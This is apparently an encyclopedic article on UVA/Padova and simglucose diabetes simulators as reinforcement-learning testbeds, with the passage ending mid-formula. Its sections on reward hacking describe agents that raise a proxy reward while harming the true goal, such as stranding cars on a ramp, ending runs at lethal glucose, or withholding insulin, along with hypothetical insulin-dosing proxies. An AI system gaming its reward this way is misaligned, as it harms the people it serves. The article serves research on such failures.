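# Type 1 diabetes glucose simulators as testbeds for misspecified insulin-dosing rewards

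## Insulin dosing, reinforcement learning and proxy rewards

Type 1 diabetes glucose simulators are computer models of how blood glucose rises and falls in people whose bodies make little or no insulin. Engineers use them to test insulin-dosing software before patients use it. Some machine-learning researchers use them to study what happens when a program learns to dose insulin from a misspecified reward, a score that differs from what the experimenters care about. Insulin dosing suits this research because a dose can do harm in several ways, on very different timescales, and the reward has to combine all of these harms into a single number.

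### Insulin and its timing

Insulin is the hormone that lets glucose pass from the blood into the body's cells. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, so the person must take it to stay alive. About 1.7 million American adults and 304,000 younger people had the disease in 2021, according to *Type 1 Diabetes*, a guide from the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases (NIDDK).

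Basal insulin is the steady background supply that the body needs even without food. Bolus insulin is the larger dose that a person takes for a meal or to bring down high glucose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual formula for a bolus, which adds a dose for food to a correction dose. The food dose is the grams of carbohydrate in the meal divided by the patient's carbohydrate ratio, which is the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers. The correction dose is current glucose minus the target, divided by the correction factor, which is how far one unit lowers glucose. For example, a patient with a carbohydrate ratio of 10 and a correction factor of 40 eats 60 grams of carbohydrate when their glucose is 200 mg/dL and their target is 120. Their bolus is 6 units for the food plus 2 for the correction. Fox and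 colleagues drop the correction if the patient has eaten in the past three hours, to avoid correcting twice for the same meal.

That rule exists because insulin delivered under the skin acts slowly. Thabit and Hovorka (2016), in *Coming of age*, a review of automated insulin delivery, write that rapid-acting insulin peaks in the blood half an hour to two hours after a dose and keeps working for three to five hours. *Faster insulin action is associated with improved glycaemic outcomes*, a study of adults on automated dosing, estimates that the effect on glucose is strongest about 79 minutes after delivery. Measurements are also delayed, because a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), the worn sensor that most automated systems rely on, reads the fluid between cells, where glucose trails the blood by 5 to 15 minutes. Insulin needs vary too, and Thabit and Hovorka put them at anywhere from a third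 to three times the planned amount, even without illness.

Too much insulin causes harm within hours. Glucose below 70 mg/dL counts as hypoglycaemia, and *Recommendations for recognizing, risk stratifying, treating, and managing children and adolescents* sets a second threshold at 54 mg/dL, below which the episode is clinically serious. Shaking and sweating are followed by drowsiness and confusion, and untreated hypoglycaemia can lead to coma or death. Some patients stop getting the warning symptoms altogether. *Brain Regulation of Cardiac Function during Hypoglycemia* reports that hypoglycaemia accounts for 6 to 10% of all deaths in people with type 1 diabetes. An injected dose can't be removed, so someone has to notice the low glucose and the patient has to eat sugar.

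Too little insulin usually leaves more time to act than too much. Glucose above 180 mg/dL, or hyperglycaemia, harms the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart over years. But without enough insulin the body also burns fat for energy and produces acids called ketones, which can build up into diabetic ketoacidosis, a medical emergency. *Hyperglycaemic crises in adults with diabetes* (Umpierrez, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives the time from first symptoms to acute illness as hours to a few days. The short end of that range matters for people on insulin pumps, because pumps infuse only rapid-acting insulin. A blocked tube leaves no background supply, and ketones can appear within four to six hours, according to *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents; Diagnostic and Therapeutic Pitfalls*. A controller that shuts off insulin completely can therefore cause an emergency quickly, as well as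 slow damage from high glucose.

### The closed loop

An artificial pancreas, or closed-loop system, combines a CGM, a control algorithm, and a pump that delivers the insulin dose the algorithm sets. Royston, Hovorka and Boughton (2025), in *Closed-loop therapy*, count six clinically approved systems, which adjust insulin every 5 to 10 minutes. In trials, these systems raised time in range, the share of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL, by 7 to 15 percentage points on average. In its 2026 standards of care, the American Diabetes Association removed certain treatment requirements that patients had to meet before starting on one. All six systems are still hybrids, meaning that the user has to enter meals, because an algorithm that responds only once the sensor shows a meal doses too late.

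Many of these algorithms use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a method much older than the artificial pancreas. A PID controller computes each dose as a weighted sum of three quantities: how far glucose is from target now, how far and for how long it has been off target in the past, and how fast it is changing. In symbols,

dose = k_P × (current gap) + k_I × (sum of past gaps) + k_D × (latest change),

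where an engineer tunes the three weights for the patient. If glucose sits slightly above target all night, the middle term grows until the dose rises enough to deal with it. If glucose climbs quickly after breakfast, the last term adds insulin before the gap is large. The method is simple and works well in practice, but it only reacts. Insulin that it gives against a meal peak may still be acting when the peak has passed, and without added safety limits a PID controller can push a patient into hypoglycaemia. The main alternative, model-predictive control, forecasts glucose and picks the doses that minimize a hand-written cost.

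### Dosing as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written dosing rule with one that a program finds by trial and error. At each step, the program, called the agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training is a search for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

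Fox and colleagues trained a separate reinforcement learning agent, a neural network, for each simulated patient. The patients eat at irregular times, and every five minutes the agent chooses how much insulin to deliver. Its reward is the negative of a glucose danger score, so safer readings give higher rewards. One clear advantage over a PID controller was that the agent delivered most of its after-meal insulin within an hour of the meal, while the PID controller took more than 90 minutes.

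The agent sees only part of the patient's condition, which researchers call partial observation. The simulator tracks thirteen quantities in the virtual body, but the agent gets only noisy sensor readings and a record of its own doses, and it is not told about meals. Fox and colleagues compensate by giving the agent the last four hours of glucose and insulin data, 48 values of each, from which it can infer that a meal has probably happened. They also trained an "oracle" agent that reads all thirteen quantities directly, which is not possible with a real patient. Its median danger score was 3.58, against 6.50 for the agent with only the sensor, so much of the task's difficulty comes from the missing information.

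Because a dose acts later, the agent has to care about future rewards. It maximizes a discounted sum,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) a discount factor between 0 and 1. Fox and colleagues set γ to 0.99. At five minutes a step, a hypoglycaemic reading 80 minutes after the dose that caused it keeps about 85% of its weight, so the agent has good reason to avoid it. A reading 24 hours later keeps less than 6%, and one a week later practically nothing.

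Kidney damage in twenty years therefore cannot enter the sum directly, so the designer has to account for it by penalizing high glucose today. The size of that penalty is a judgement, and designers differ on it. *GUIDE* (2026), which describes a learning system that recommends actions to people with type 1 diabetes, notes that the field has no standard reward.

### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

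The standard terms for discussing misspecified rewards come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which reports experiments in traffic control, epidemic policy, an Atari game and glucose control. The true reward is the quantity by which the experimenters judge a policy. The proxy reward is the quantity the agent is trained to maximize instead, usually because it is easier to measure or optimize. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward.

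An agent that doses insulin badly by every measure is not reward hacking, because hacking requires success on the proxy. Pan and colleagues therefore looked at how results change as agents become more capable. In one traffic experiment, the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge a car onto the highway smoothly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp permanently, which kept the highway traffic fast but left the passengers stuck.

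Only five of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues built led to a drop in true reward. In the Atari game, they rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used game points as the true reward. The better agents survived longer, passed more checkpoints and earned more points. Reward hacking can also occur when the proxy and true reward are clearly positively correlated, as Pan and colleagues found in several pairs. The correlation holds for the situations that one particular policy brings about, and may not hold once training changes the policy.

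Fox and colleagues identified this kind of problem in their own reward function. Because the reward is always negative, an agent can increase its total by driving glucose to a lethal extreme, which ends the simulation early. They therefore added a penalty of 100,000 for ending a run that way.

### Three kinds of misspecification

Pan and colleagues sort misspecified proxies into three kinds. The insulin examples below are illustrations, and none is an experiment that anyone ran.

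A **misweighted** proxy contains the same terms as the true reward but in different proportions. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a diabetes testbed whose reward includes a bonus of 0.2 for each step with glucose between 90 and 140 mg/dL and no intervention. The reward also includes a penalty of 0.005 times the size of a bolus, plus another 0.005 for giving one at all. On those terms alone, a 10-unit bolus incurs a penalty of 0.055, which one extra bonus step more than offsets. If a designer worried about overdosing made the size penalty a hundred times larger, the penalty for the same bolus would be about 5, and it would take about 25 extra bonus steps to offset it. An agent could then score best by skipping meal doses and letting glucose climb.

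**Ontological misspecification** occurs when the proxy captures the same broad idea through a different concept, as when average speed stands in for commuting time. For insulin, suppose the designer wants good glucose control and rewards the agent for keeping the daily average near 150 mg/dL. A patient who spends half the day at 50 and half at 250 earns the agent the same reward as one who stays at 150 throughout, though the first is in danger for twelve hours. Pan and colleagues place their own glucose experiment in this class because it trains the agent on health risk and evaluates it on treatment cost.

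In a scope error, the proxy measures the right thing over too small a domain. For example, measuring traffic only on highways pushes congestion onto local streets. An insulin-dosing reward would have this error if it counted glucose only in the two hours after each meal. Because a dose works for three to five hours, an oversized bolus could flatten the meal peak within those two hours and cause a severe low afterward. *GUIDE* scores each decision on the glucose predicted for the following hour, which ends before insulin has its strongest effect. This is not a scope error if the agent also adds up the rewards from later decisions, which cover the later hours, but it would be if the designer judged each dose by its own hour alone.

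These classes overlap. One of the epidemic proxies omits the political cost of restrictions, and Pan and colleagues call it ontological, but it could equally be called a misweighting with a weight of zero. For someone designing an insulin reward, the label matters less than finding out which harm the proxy omits or penalizes too little.

### What a simulator adds

Pan and colleagues point out that in many applications people observe the true reward only occasionally or never. A hospital bill arrives weeks after the doses that led to it, and nerve damage takes years to show. In a simulator, the experimenter has the virtual patient's glucose and insulin dose at every step and can apply any reward formula to them, so one run yields both the proxy and the true reward. If the two diverge during training, the experimenter can see when.

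The other reason is safety, because an agent that learns by trial and error makes dosing errors along the way. Fox and colleagues trained each agent on 300 rounds of 20 simulated days, more than sixteen years of dosing for one patient. They used the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for preclinical tests of insulin controllers. Testing took even more simulated time because the worst outcomes were rare. They counted a run as a catastrophic failure if glucose fell below 5 mg/dL. One version of their agent had no such failure in the first twelve years of test data, but had twenty over the full test, which covered about 246 years in runs of ten days each.

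## The UVA/Padova simulator and what the FDA accepted

The UVA/Padova simulator, which Fox and colleagues used, began as a model of people without diabetes. Engineers at the University of Padova, working with the University of Virginia (UVA), fitted it to data from 204 healthy volunteers. Each volunteer ate a meal containing a tracer, which is glucose with a detectable label, and received two more tracers by infusion. The tracers made it possible to measure how fast glucose from the meal entered the blood, how much the liver released and how much the tissues took up. Measuring blood glucose alone can't separate these flows, because different combinations can produce the same glucose curve. To represent type 1 diabetes, the engineers removed the pancreas's insulin secretion from the model and added insulin delivered under the skin.

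### One meal and one bolus

The model divides the body into compartments that hold glucose or insulin. Each compartment has an equation that sets its rate of change per minute, written d/dt, equal to inflow minus outflow. Visentin sets out these equations in a doctoral thesis at the University of Padova. They can be followed through an example from *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009), in which virtual patients received a 5-unit bolus and then 75 grams of carbohydrate.

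The carbohydrate passes through the stomach, first as solids and then as liquid, and on to the gut:

dQ_sto1/dt = D·δ(t) − k_gri·Q_sto1

dQ_sto2/dt = k_gri·Q_sto1 − k_empt·Q_sto2

dQ_gut/dt = k_empt·Q_sto2 − k_abs·Q_gut

Ra = f·k_abs·Q_gut / BW

D is the carbohydrate eaten, here 75,000 mg, and δ(t) is a pulse that puts it all in the stomach at once. Q_sto1, Q_sto2 and Q_gut are the milligrams of glucose in the stomach's solid stage, its liquid stage and the gut. The constants k_gri, k_empt and k_abs set the speed of grinding, stomach emptying and absorption. Ra is the rate at which glucose appears in the blood, per kilogram of body weight BW, and f is the fraction of absorbed glucose that reaches the blood.

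The stomach empties at close to a maximum rate, k_max, when it is full or nearly empty, and slows towards a minimum, k_min, in between. When Visentin later fitted the model to real breakfasts, the median k_max was 0.040 per minute and the median k_min was 0.015. Half of the liquid would leave the stomach in about 17 minutes at k_max and about 46 minutes at k_min.

The glucose then enters the blood and spreads into the tissues:

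dG_p/dt = Ra + EGP − U_ii − E − k_1·G_p + k_2·G_t

dG_t/dt = k_1·G_p − k_2·G_t − U_id

G_p is the glucose in the plasma and in tissues that exchange with it quickly, and G_t is the glucose in slower tissues such as muscle and fat, both in mg per kilogram. The constants k_1 and k_2 set the rates of exchange between them. EGP is the body's glucose production, mostly by the liver. U_ii is the steady, insulin-independent uptake by the brain and red blood cells, and U_id is the insulin-dependent uptake. E is the loss in urine, which starts only above a threshold. Dividing G_p by V_G, the volume through which glucose spreads, gives the blood glucose G in mg/dL.

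Meanwhile the 5 units of insulin are still under the skin:

dI_sc1/dt = IIR − (k_d + k_a1)·I_sc1

dI_sc2/dt = k_d·I_sc1 − k_a2·I_sc2

Ra_I = k_a1·I_sc1 + k_a2·I_sc2

IIR is the rate at which the pump infuses insulin, with basal and bolus counted together. I_sc1 is insulin whose molecules still cling together in clusters, and I_sc2 is insulin that has separated into single molecules. Clusters break up at rate k_d, and the two forms enter the blood at rates k_a1 and k_a2. Their combined flow into the blood is Ra_I. Insulin then moves between the plasma and the liver, and both break it down:

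dI_p/dt = Ra_I + m_1·I_l − (m_2 + m_4)·I_p

dI_l/dt = m_2·I_p − (m_1 + m_3)·I_l

I_p and I_l are the amounts of insulin in the plasma and liver, and m_1 and m_2 set the exchange between them. m_3 sets the breakdown of insulin in the liver, and m_4 sets its breakdown elsewhere. Dividing I_p by a volume V_I gives the plasma insulin concentration, I.

Insulin in the plasma still doesn't act on glucose immediately:

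dX/dt = p_2U·(I − I_b − X)

U_id = (V_m0 + V_mx·X)·G_t / (K_m0 + G_t)

EGP = k_p1 − k_p2·G_p − k_p3·X_L

X is the delayed action of insulin on the tissues. It moves at rate p_2U towards the amount by which plasma insulin exceeds its basal level, I_b. V_m0 is the tissues' capacity to take up glucose at basal insulin, V_mx is the capacity that each unit of X adds, and K_m0 is the tissue glucose at which uptake reaches half the total capacity. In the liver equation, k_p1 is the glucose production that would occur with no glucose or insulin present, and k_p2 and k_p3 are how strongly glucose and insulin suppress it. X_L is plasma insulin after two successive delays, each with rate constant k_i. V_mx and k_p3 together determine a patient's insulin sensitivity.

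The bolus therefore has to pass through several compartments before it lowers glucose, and glucose from the meal can reach the blood first. The same delays keep the insulin acting after the meal has been absorbed. When Kovatchev and colleagues ran a PID controller in the simulator, it caused hypoglycemia a few hours after meals, although they note that different tuning might have done better.

### Virtual patients, sensors and pumps

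Kovatchev and colleagues gave three virtual patients the same meal and bolus and got three different glucose curves, because each patient has their own parameter values. The 2008 model has 26 free parameters. Its developers drew 300 sets of values at random, one each for 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. They had no suitable tracer data from people with diabetes, so they took the parameters' spread and correlations from the healthy adults. They then shifted some averages, for example by raising glucose production to represent diabetes and insulin sensitivity to represent children, as Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*.

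A controller sees a sensor reading instead of G itself. The sensor model starts with the lag between blood and the fluid between cells:

dG_s/dt = (G − G_s) / T_s

G_s is the glucose in that fluid and T_s is the time constant of the lag. The simulator then adds a calibration error and random noise in which each error resembles the one before it, so a controller can receive several readings in a row that are wrong in the same direction. Kovatchev and colleagues compared the simulated errors with those of 56 real sensors on 28 patients. About 67% of simulated errors and 68% of real ones were within 10 mg/dL, and the two distributions did not differ significantly in a statistical test.

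This sensor adds the last of the thirteen quantities that Fox and colleagues' oracle agent had access to. The pump model adds no bodily quantity and delivers insulin in small separate amounts, as a real pump does.

Kovatchev and colleagues used the complete simulator to study a pump failure that nobody could test on a person. The pump jammed at its maximum rate and delivered 300 units of insulin to simulated patients whose glucose had been stable at 110 mg/dL. Glucose fell to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes in a patient with very high insulin sensitivity, but took more than two hours to do so in one with very low sensitivity.

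### Accepted and approved

In January 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of closed-loop controllers. Developers could then support a request for a human trial with simulation results instead of animal data. In April 2008, the agency allowed Kovatchev and colleagues to begin a human trial based on simulation results alone.

Human trials remained necessary. Kovatchev and colleagues write that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in people, and that simulation is useful for ruling out bad controllers and testing extreme situations. They also warn that it was premature to call the simulator FDA-approved, and say it was correct to describe it as accepted for certain types of preclinical experiments.

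Many later papers say "approved" anyway. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* calls UVA/Padova the only FDA-approved simulator for validating insulin control algorithms. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* also says the FDA approved it, then reports experiments on a separate open-source Python version. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, which trains a dosing agent with deep reinforcement learning, uses the more accurate "accepted".

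The FDA's 2008 decision concerned the software that Kovatchev and colleagues submitted and its use as one kind of evidence in an application for a trial. It did not establish that the simulator is accurate in general, or that a policy that does well in it is ready for patients. The phrase "FDA-approved simulator" can suggest either, because FDA approval of a drug or device usually means that the agency has judged it safe and effective for patients.

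The FDA's acceptance also covered less than most reinforcement learning experiments need. Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA had accepted both the 2008 version and its 2013 successor only for single-meal scenarios. They warn that simulations of several meals, though possible, would not be realistic, because a virtual patient's parameters stay constant through the day. Fox and colleagues' 20-day training runs are well outside that scope. This is a smaller problem for research on reward hacking than for research on treatment, because reward hacking research mainly needs an environment in which the proxy and the true reward can diverge. A claim that a trained agent would control a real patient's glucose for weeks needs other evidence.

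### Low glucose and the 2013 version

The 2008 version produced too few lows. In its equations, tissue uptake declines as glucose falls and the liver releases more, so the fall slows down. But experiments in people with type 1 diabetes had found that insulin's effect grows once glucose drops below a certain level. Dalla Man and colleagues added this to the uptake equation:

U_id = [V_m0 + V_mx·X·(1 + r_1·risk)]·G_t / (K_m0 + G_t)

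The term "risk" is zero when glucose is at or above the patient's basal level, the level that basal insulin maintains without meals. It grows as glucose falls below that level, until glucose reaches 60 mg/dL. The parameter r_1 sets how much the risk term strengthens insulin's effect.

The 2013 version also added glucagon, the hormone that makes the liver release glucose when the blood has too little:

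EGP = k_p1 − k_p2·G_p − k_p3·X_L + ξ·X_H

X_H is the delayed action of glucagon above its basal level, and ξ is the liver's response to it. Glucagon secretion rises when glucose is low or falling, and the response is weaker in virtual patients who have had diabetes for longer. Of the two additions, stronger insulin action deepens a low and glucagon helps to end it.

Dalla Man and colleagues checked the uptake term on 32 patients whose glucose fell to 50 mg/dL under controlled insulin infusion. They fitted a simpler model, with the same risk term but no glucagon, to the data down to 60 mg/dL and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were too low, as they expected. They attribute this to the body's defence against low glucose, although a risk term that was too strong would have a similar effect.

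The 2013 version also has a new set of virtual patients. Their average basal glucose is about 120 mg/dL, down from about 140 and closer to the targets in clinical trials. The new set excludes implausible patients, such as anyone whose glucose would settle at 300 mg/dL or less without insulin. The average adult carbohydrate ratio rose from 10.5 to 15.9 grams per unit, partly because the calculation changed. At those ratios, the 75-gram meal calls for about 7.1 units in the 2008 version and 4.7 in the 2013 version, so a dosing rule tuned on one set of patients may not suit the other. The Python implementation common in reinforcement learning, simglucose, follows the 2008 model.

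### Simulated glucose against clinical data

Visentin compared both versions with data from 24 adults with type 1 diabetes, who each stayed in hospital twice for 22 hours and ate dinner and breakfast during each stay. This gave 96 glucose traces, each starting at a meal. For each trace, Visentin gave all 100 virtual adults the same carbohydrate and insulin as the real patient, and kept the virtual adult whose glucose best fitted the trace. The table compares the real traces with these matches.

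| Measure | Real patients | 2013 version | 2008 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 156.9 | 157.3 | 155.9 |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 4.0% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Episodes below 70 mg/dL | 37 | 32 | 19 |
| Episodes above 180 mg/dL | 72 | 67 | 61 |

Mean glucose was nearly the same in the real patients and both simulator versions, but the 2008 version produced only about half as many episodes of low glucose as the real patients had. The 2013 version came much closer to the real number, though its simulated patients spent significantly more time with low glucose. Visentin also graded the matches with an error grid, which judges glucose errors by whether they would matter clinically. When glucose was low, 86% of points from the 2013 version were accurate or harmlessly wrong, compared with 41% for the 2008 version. Both versions scored above 99% at normal and high glucose.

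These results make the simulator look somewhat better than it is, because Visentin chose each match after seeing the real trace. They show that one of 100 virtual adults usually behaves like a given patient after a given meal, but not that the simulator could have predicted that patient's glucose in advance. The carbohydrate ratios within each matched pair also differed by 67% on average. Visentin attributes much of this difference to poor ratios in the real patients, and found that 14 of the 23 patients with the largest mismatches would have done better with a ratio closer to the virtual one. Restricting the search to virtual adults with similar ratios still produced a match in most cases.

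A more serious failure was that no single virtual adult could match the same person's glucose after both dinner and breakfast. Visentin investigated this with 141 traces from 47 patients, who each had three 23-hour stays with dinner, breakfast and lunch. This time the study fitted the 2013 model's parameters to each trace, using the simulator's parameter distribution as the starting assumption. The model did not fit the data well enough when only the speed of meal absorption could vary between meals. Once insulin sensitivity could also differ between breakfast and the later meals, the model accounted for 96% of the variation in glucose on average.

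That figure measures how well the model can describe data it has been given, which is easier than predicting new data. Visentin also fed the measured plasma insulin directly into the model, so the fits did not test the equations for insulin under the skin. An insulin-dosing agent depends heavily on those equations because they determine how long each dose takes to act.

### Variation within the day

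Visentin modeled how insulin sensitivity changes over the day using data from 20 patients who had eaten identical 50-gram meals at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Sensitivity was lowest at breakfast on average, but the patients varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Visentin therefore sorted them into seven patterns, such as low at breakfast and high for the rest of the day, and assigned the patterns to virtual patients at the same frequencies. In a low period, sensitivity drops to about 40% of its high value, and random variation changes it from day to day. The frequencies are rough estimates, since two of the seven patterns came from one patient each.

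With these patterns included, simulated glucose rose most after breakfast, as it did in the real patients. But the simulated peaks were too low and too late. After breakfast, simulated glucose peaked 109 mg/dL above its starting level at 125 minutes, compared with 136 mg/dL at 81 minutes in the patients. After dinner, it rose 81 mg/dL, compared with 125 mg/dL in the patients. Visentin suggests that the real patients were less sensitive to insulin than the virtual ones. The slower, smaller rise in the simulator gives a controller more time to respond than it would have with the real patients.

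Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, built daily variation into a new version of the simulator, including the dawn phenomenon, a rise in glucose towards the end of the night. They updated the models of fast-acting insulin and sensor error, and added inhaled insulin and insulin delivered into the skin instead of under it. They say these changes extend the simulator's valid range from a single meal to a single day. A typical reinforcement learning run is still much longer than that. They describe the 2013 version as the one the FDA accepted.

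Some users lack the newer features. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies for Patients* used version 3.2 of the commercial software, which has 33 virtual patients and keeps insulin sensitivity constant all day.

A 2025 clinical trial applied the model to real patients through digital twins, which are virtual patients fitted to one person's data. Time in range rose from 72% to 77%, and HbA1c, which reflects average blood glucose over two to three months, fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. The trial is evidence that the model can help improve treatment for people whose glucose is already fairly well controlled. It is weaker evidence of how the model behaves under a dosing policy very different from any that patients use, and a learning agent may learn such a policy.

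### What the model leaves out

Exercise can lower glucose sharply, but the 2008 and 2013 versions of UVA/Padova don't model it, and neither do the 2018 additions. When Visentin fitted the model to the 47 patients, the final hours of each record had to be removed because the patients had exercised. In *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, Resalat and colleagues (2019) used data from 20 real patients to build an alternative set of virtual patients that includes exercise.

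None of the three versions models illness or stress hormones such as cortisol and adrenaline. Visentin describes the effect of these hormones as modest compared with that of insulin and glucagon, which is a reasonable argument for leaving them out of a model of one meal. The omission matters more over weeks, because a real patient will sometimes be ill or stressed and need a different amount of insulin. The simulator also simplifies meals by taking only the grams of carbohydrate as input, and its absorption parameters come from a test meal of quickly absorbed carbohydrate. In Visentin's fits, real lunches and dinners left the stomach more slowly.

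The model also doesn't simulate ketones. If a controller stops all insulin, a virtual patient's glucose rises until uptake and losses in urine balance the liver's production, then levels off. In a real patient on a pump, ketones would soon become dangerous. A reward based on simulated glucose can penalize the high reading but can't detect ketoacidosis, so an agent that withholds insulin for half a day is penalized only for high glucose, unless the designer makes that penalty large enough to account for ketoacidosis too.

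## Setting up simglucose as a reinforcement-learning environment

*Simglucose* (Xie, 2018) is a Python rewrite of the 2008 UVA/Padova model, made so that learning agents could train on it. It is free and open source and includes 30 virtual patients: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. Xie offers it for research only, and the FDA's acceptance of the original simulator doesn't extend to a separate rewrite, even one that uses the same equations. Like the 2008 version, simglucose produces too few episodes of low blood glucose.

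### What the package provides

Simglucose follows the interface of OpenAI Gym, a standard set of commands that lets one learning program run in many environments. At each step the agent sends an insulin dose, and the environment returns an observation (a single sensor reading), a reward, a flag that marks the end of the run, and extra information. The user picks the patient, the sensor and the pump, and Xie's examples pair a Dexcom sensor with an Insulet pump. Meals come from a random generator or from a list the user writes. One of Xie's lists has 45 grams of carbohydrate at 7 a.m., 70 at noon, 15 at 4 p.m., 80 at 6 p.m. and 10 at 11 p.m.

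In the Gym version, the agent's action is one number, the basal rate. Controllers outside Gym set basal and bolus insulin separately. This restriction does not limit the agent much, because it can imitate a bolus by raising the basal rate sharply for one step. Xie says that, ideally, the agent would control glucose this way, without asking the patient to take boluses.

Since September 2018, the extra information has included the patient's full internal state. Experimenters can use this state to score a run on quantities that the agent never observes. They can also pass it to the agent, as Fox and colleagues did deliberately with their oracle, but doing so by accident would produce results that no real device could match.

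The default reward is the drop in a glucose risk index since the previous step:

r_t = risk_{t−1} − risk_t

A patient who stays at 300 mg/dL earns the agent zero at every step, and so does a patient who stays at 110. If the experimenter adds up these rewards without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and the total is risk₀ − risk_T, where T is the last step. A patient could then start the day at 110, spend most of it at 300 and return to 110 by the end, and the agent would lose nothing. Discounting changes this. With a discount factor γ, the total becomes

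risk₀ − (1 − γ)·(risk₁ + γ·risk₂ + … + γ^(T−2)·risk_{T−1}) − γ^(T−1)·risk_T

so every risky step now costs something, at 1% of its full value when γ is 0.99. Over a long run, an agent that maximizes this total also minimizes discounted risk, which is a sensible goal. But a researcher who compares finished agents by their undiscounted reward would learn only how each run started and ended.

Users can replace the default reward with any function of the past hour's glucose. Xie's example gives a reward of 1 for a reading in range, −1 for a reading above 180 mg/dL and −2 for a reading below 70 mg/dL.

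The stopping flag ends a run when glucose becomes too extreme, but Xie's documentation doesn't give the thresholds, and researchers choose their own. Fox and colleagues penalize the agent for ending a run below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. In *Example*, a University of Massachusetts tutorial on safe reinforcement learning for diabetes, runs stop below 36 or above 350 mg/dL. If a patient's glucose rose to 400 mg/dL after a large dinner, the tutorial's rule would end the run, while Fox and colleagues' rule would give the agent time to bring the glucose down.

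The project is still available but changes slowly. The entry *simglucose* in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates the last change to 18 April 2025 and lists 23 open issues. At the catalogue's last count of contributors, Xie had made 79 of the 97 recorded code changes, so maintenance depends largely on one person. The newest packaged version is 0.2.11, and the last dated release note is from August 2023, when simglucose gained support for Gymnasium, the successor to Gym.

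Some of the fixes in the release notes directly affect experiments, such as those to the random seeds in 2021 and the risk index calculation in 2023. Xie also warns of minor differences between the packaged version and the one in the repository. The recommended citation in the documentation is for version 0.2.1, from 2018, whichever version was run, so the citation alone doesn't show which code produced a paper's results.

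### Observations and meals

A single sensor reading is a poor basis for choosing a dose. A patient at 150 mg/dL whose glucose is climbing after lunch needs insulin, but a patient with the same reading and a large bolus still acting may need none. Fox and colleagues give their agent a four-hour history so that it can distinguish these cases. Four hours covers most of a dose's duration of action, so the history includes nearly all of the insulin that is still lowering glucose.

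The agent's glucose readings run only from 40 to 400 mg/dL, so it can't distinguish a moderate low from a lethal one if both are below 40. It has no clock, and it can't detect trends that take longer than four hours to appear, such as a week of rising insulin needs. Fox and colleagues tried longer histories and found no benefit, but they note that longer histories might help in a more realistic simulator. The simulated patients' parameters never change, so there are no slow trends for the agent to learn.

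Fox and colleagues also wrote their own meal generator. It estimates a patient's daily carbohydrate from weight, height and age, assuming that carbohydrate supplies 45% of calories. Breakfast, lunch and dinner each have a 95% chance of occurring, at times that vary around 7 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. with a standard deviation of an hour. Three small snacks each have a 30% chance, and the size of every meal varies by about 15%. The patient therefore skips at least one main meal about one day in seven, so a controller that gave a large bolus at noon every day would sometimes give it when the patient was skipping lunch. A bug in the generator assigned many patients the wrong age, which Fox and colleagues estimate changed their calculated calorie needs by no more than 10%.

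People with diabetes often take insulin before eating, but the agent gets no notice of these meals, so it could do the same only for a meal it could predict. Fox and colleagues tested this by giving one virtual adult the same three meals every day. When they reduced the standard deviation of the meal times from ten hours to six minutes, the agent's mean risk fell by nearly 24% and the PID controller's by 12%. They conclude that the agent makes better use of a predictable schedule than the PID controller does. The result is suggestive, but the agent had little to tell the time by, since it had no clock and the gaps between main meals were longer than its four-hour window.

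### Doses and the learning algorithm

Every five minutes, the agent picks a dose between zero and a maximum. The maximum has to differ between patients because the 30 virtual patients need from about 16 to 68 units of insulin a day. Fox and colleagues set it at 43.2 times the patient's basal rate. Five minutes at that rate delivers 3.6 hours' worth of basal insulin, which they consider roughly a normal meal bolus. For a patient whose basal rate is 1 unit an hour, the maximum dose is 3.6 units. This lets the agent cover a meal within a few steps and limits the harm from a single bad choice, but the agent can still overdose the patient by choosing the maximum several times in a row. When Fox and colleagues removed the patient-specific scaling for four patients prone to dangerously low glucose, median risk rose from 9.92 to 11.23.

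A function squeezes the neural network's output into the range from −1 to 1, and the negative half of that range means no insulin. Patients need little insulin for most of the day, and this design lets the agent give none without hitting an exact value. It also makes early training safer, because an untrained network whose outputs scatter around zero gives no insulin about half the time. Fox and colleagues tested a version for one child in which the whole output range delivered insulin, and catastrophic failures rose from none to 6.6% of runs. The drawback of assigning half the range to zero insulin is that withholding insulin altogether becomes just as easy to learn, as happened with the agents trained on one adolescent.

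Fox and colleagues first tried a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each dose on a fixed list. They found it impractical because the list had to range from tiny basal doses to meal boluses, and an agent that explores by picking from it at random will sometimes give a large dose at a dangerous time.

They switched to soft actor-critic, which can choose any dose in the range. One network, the actor, outputs an average dose and a spread, and the agent draws its dose at random from that distribution. Another network, the critic, estimates how much future reward will follow from a given dose in a given situation. Training shifts the actor towards doses that the critic rates highly. At each step, the quantity to maximize is

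r_t + α·H_t

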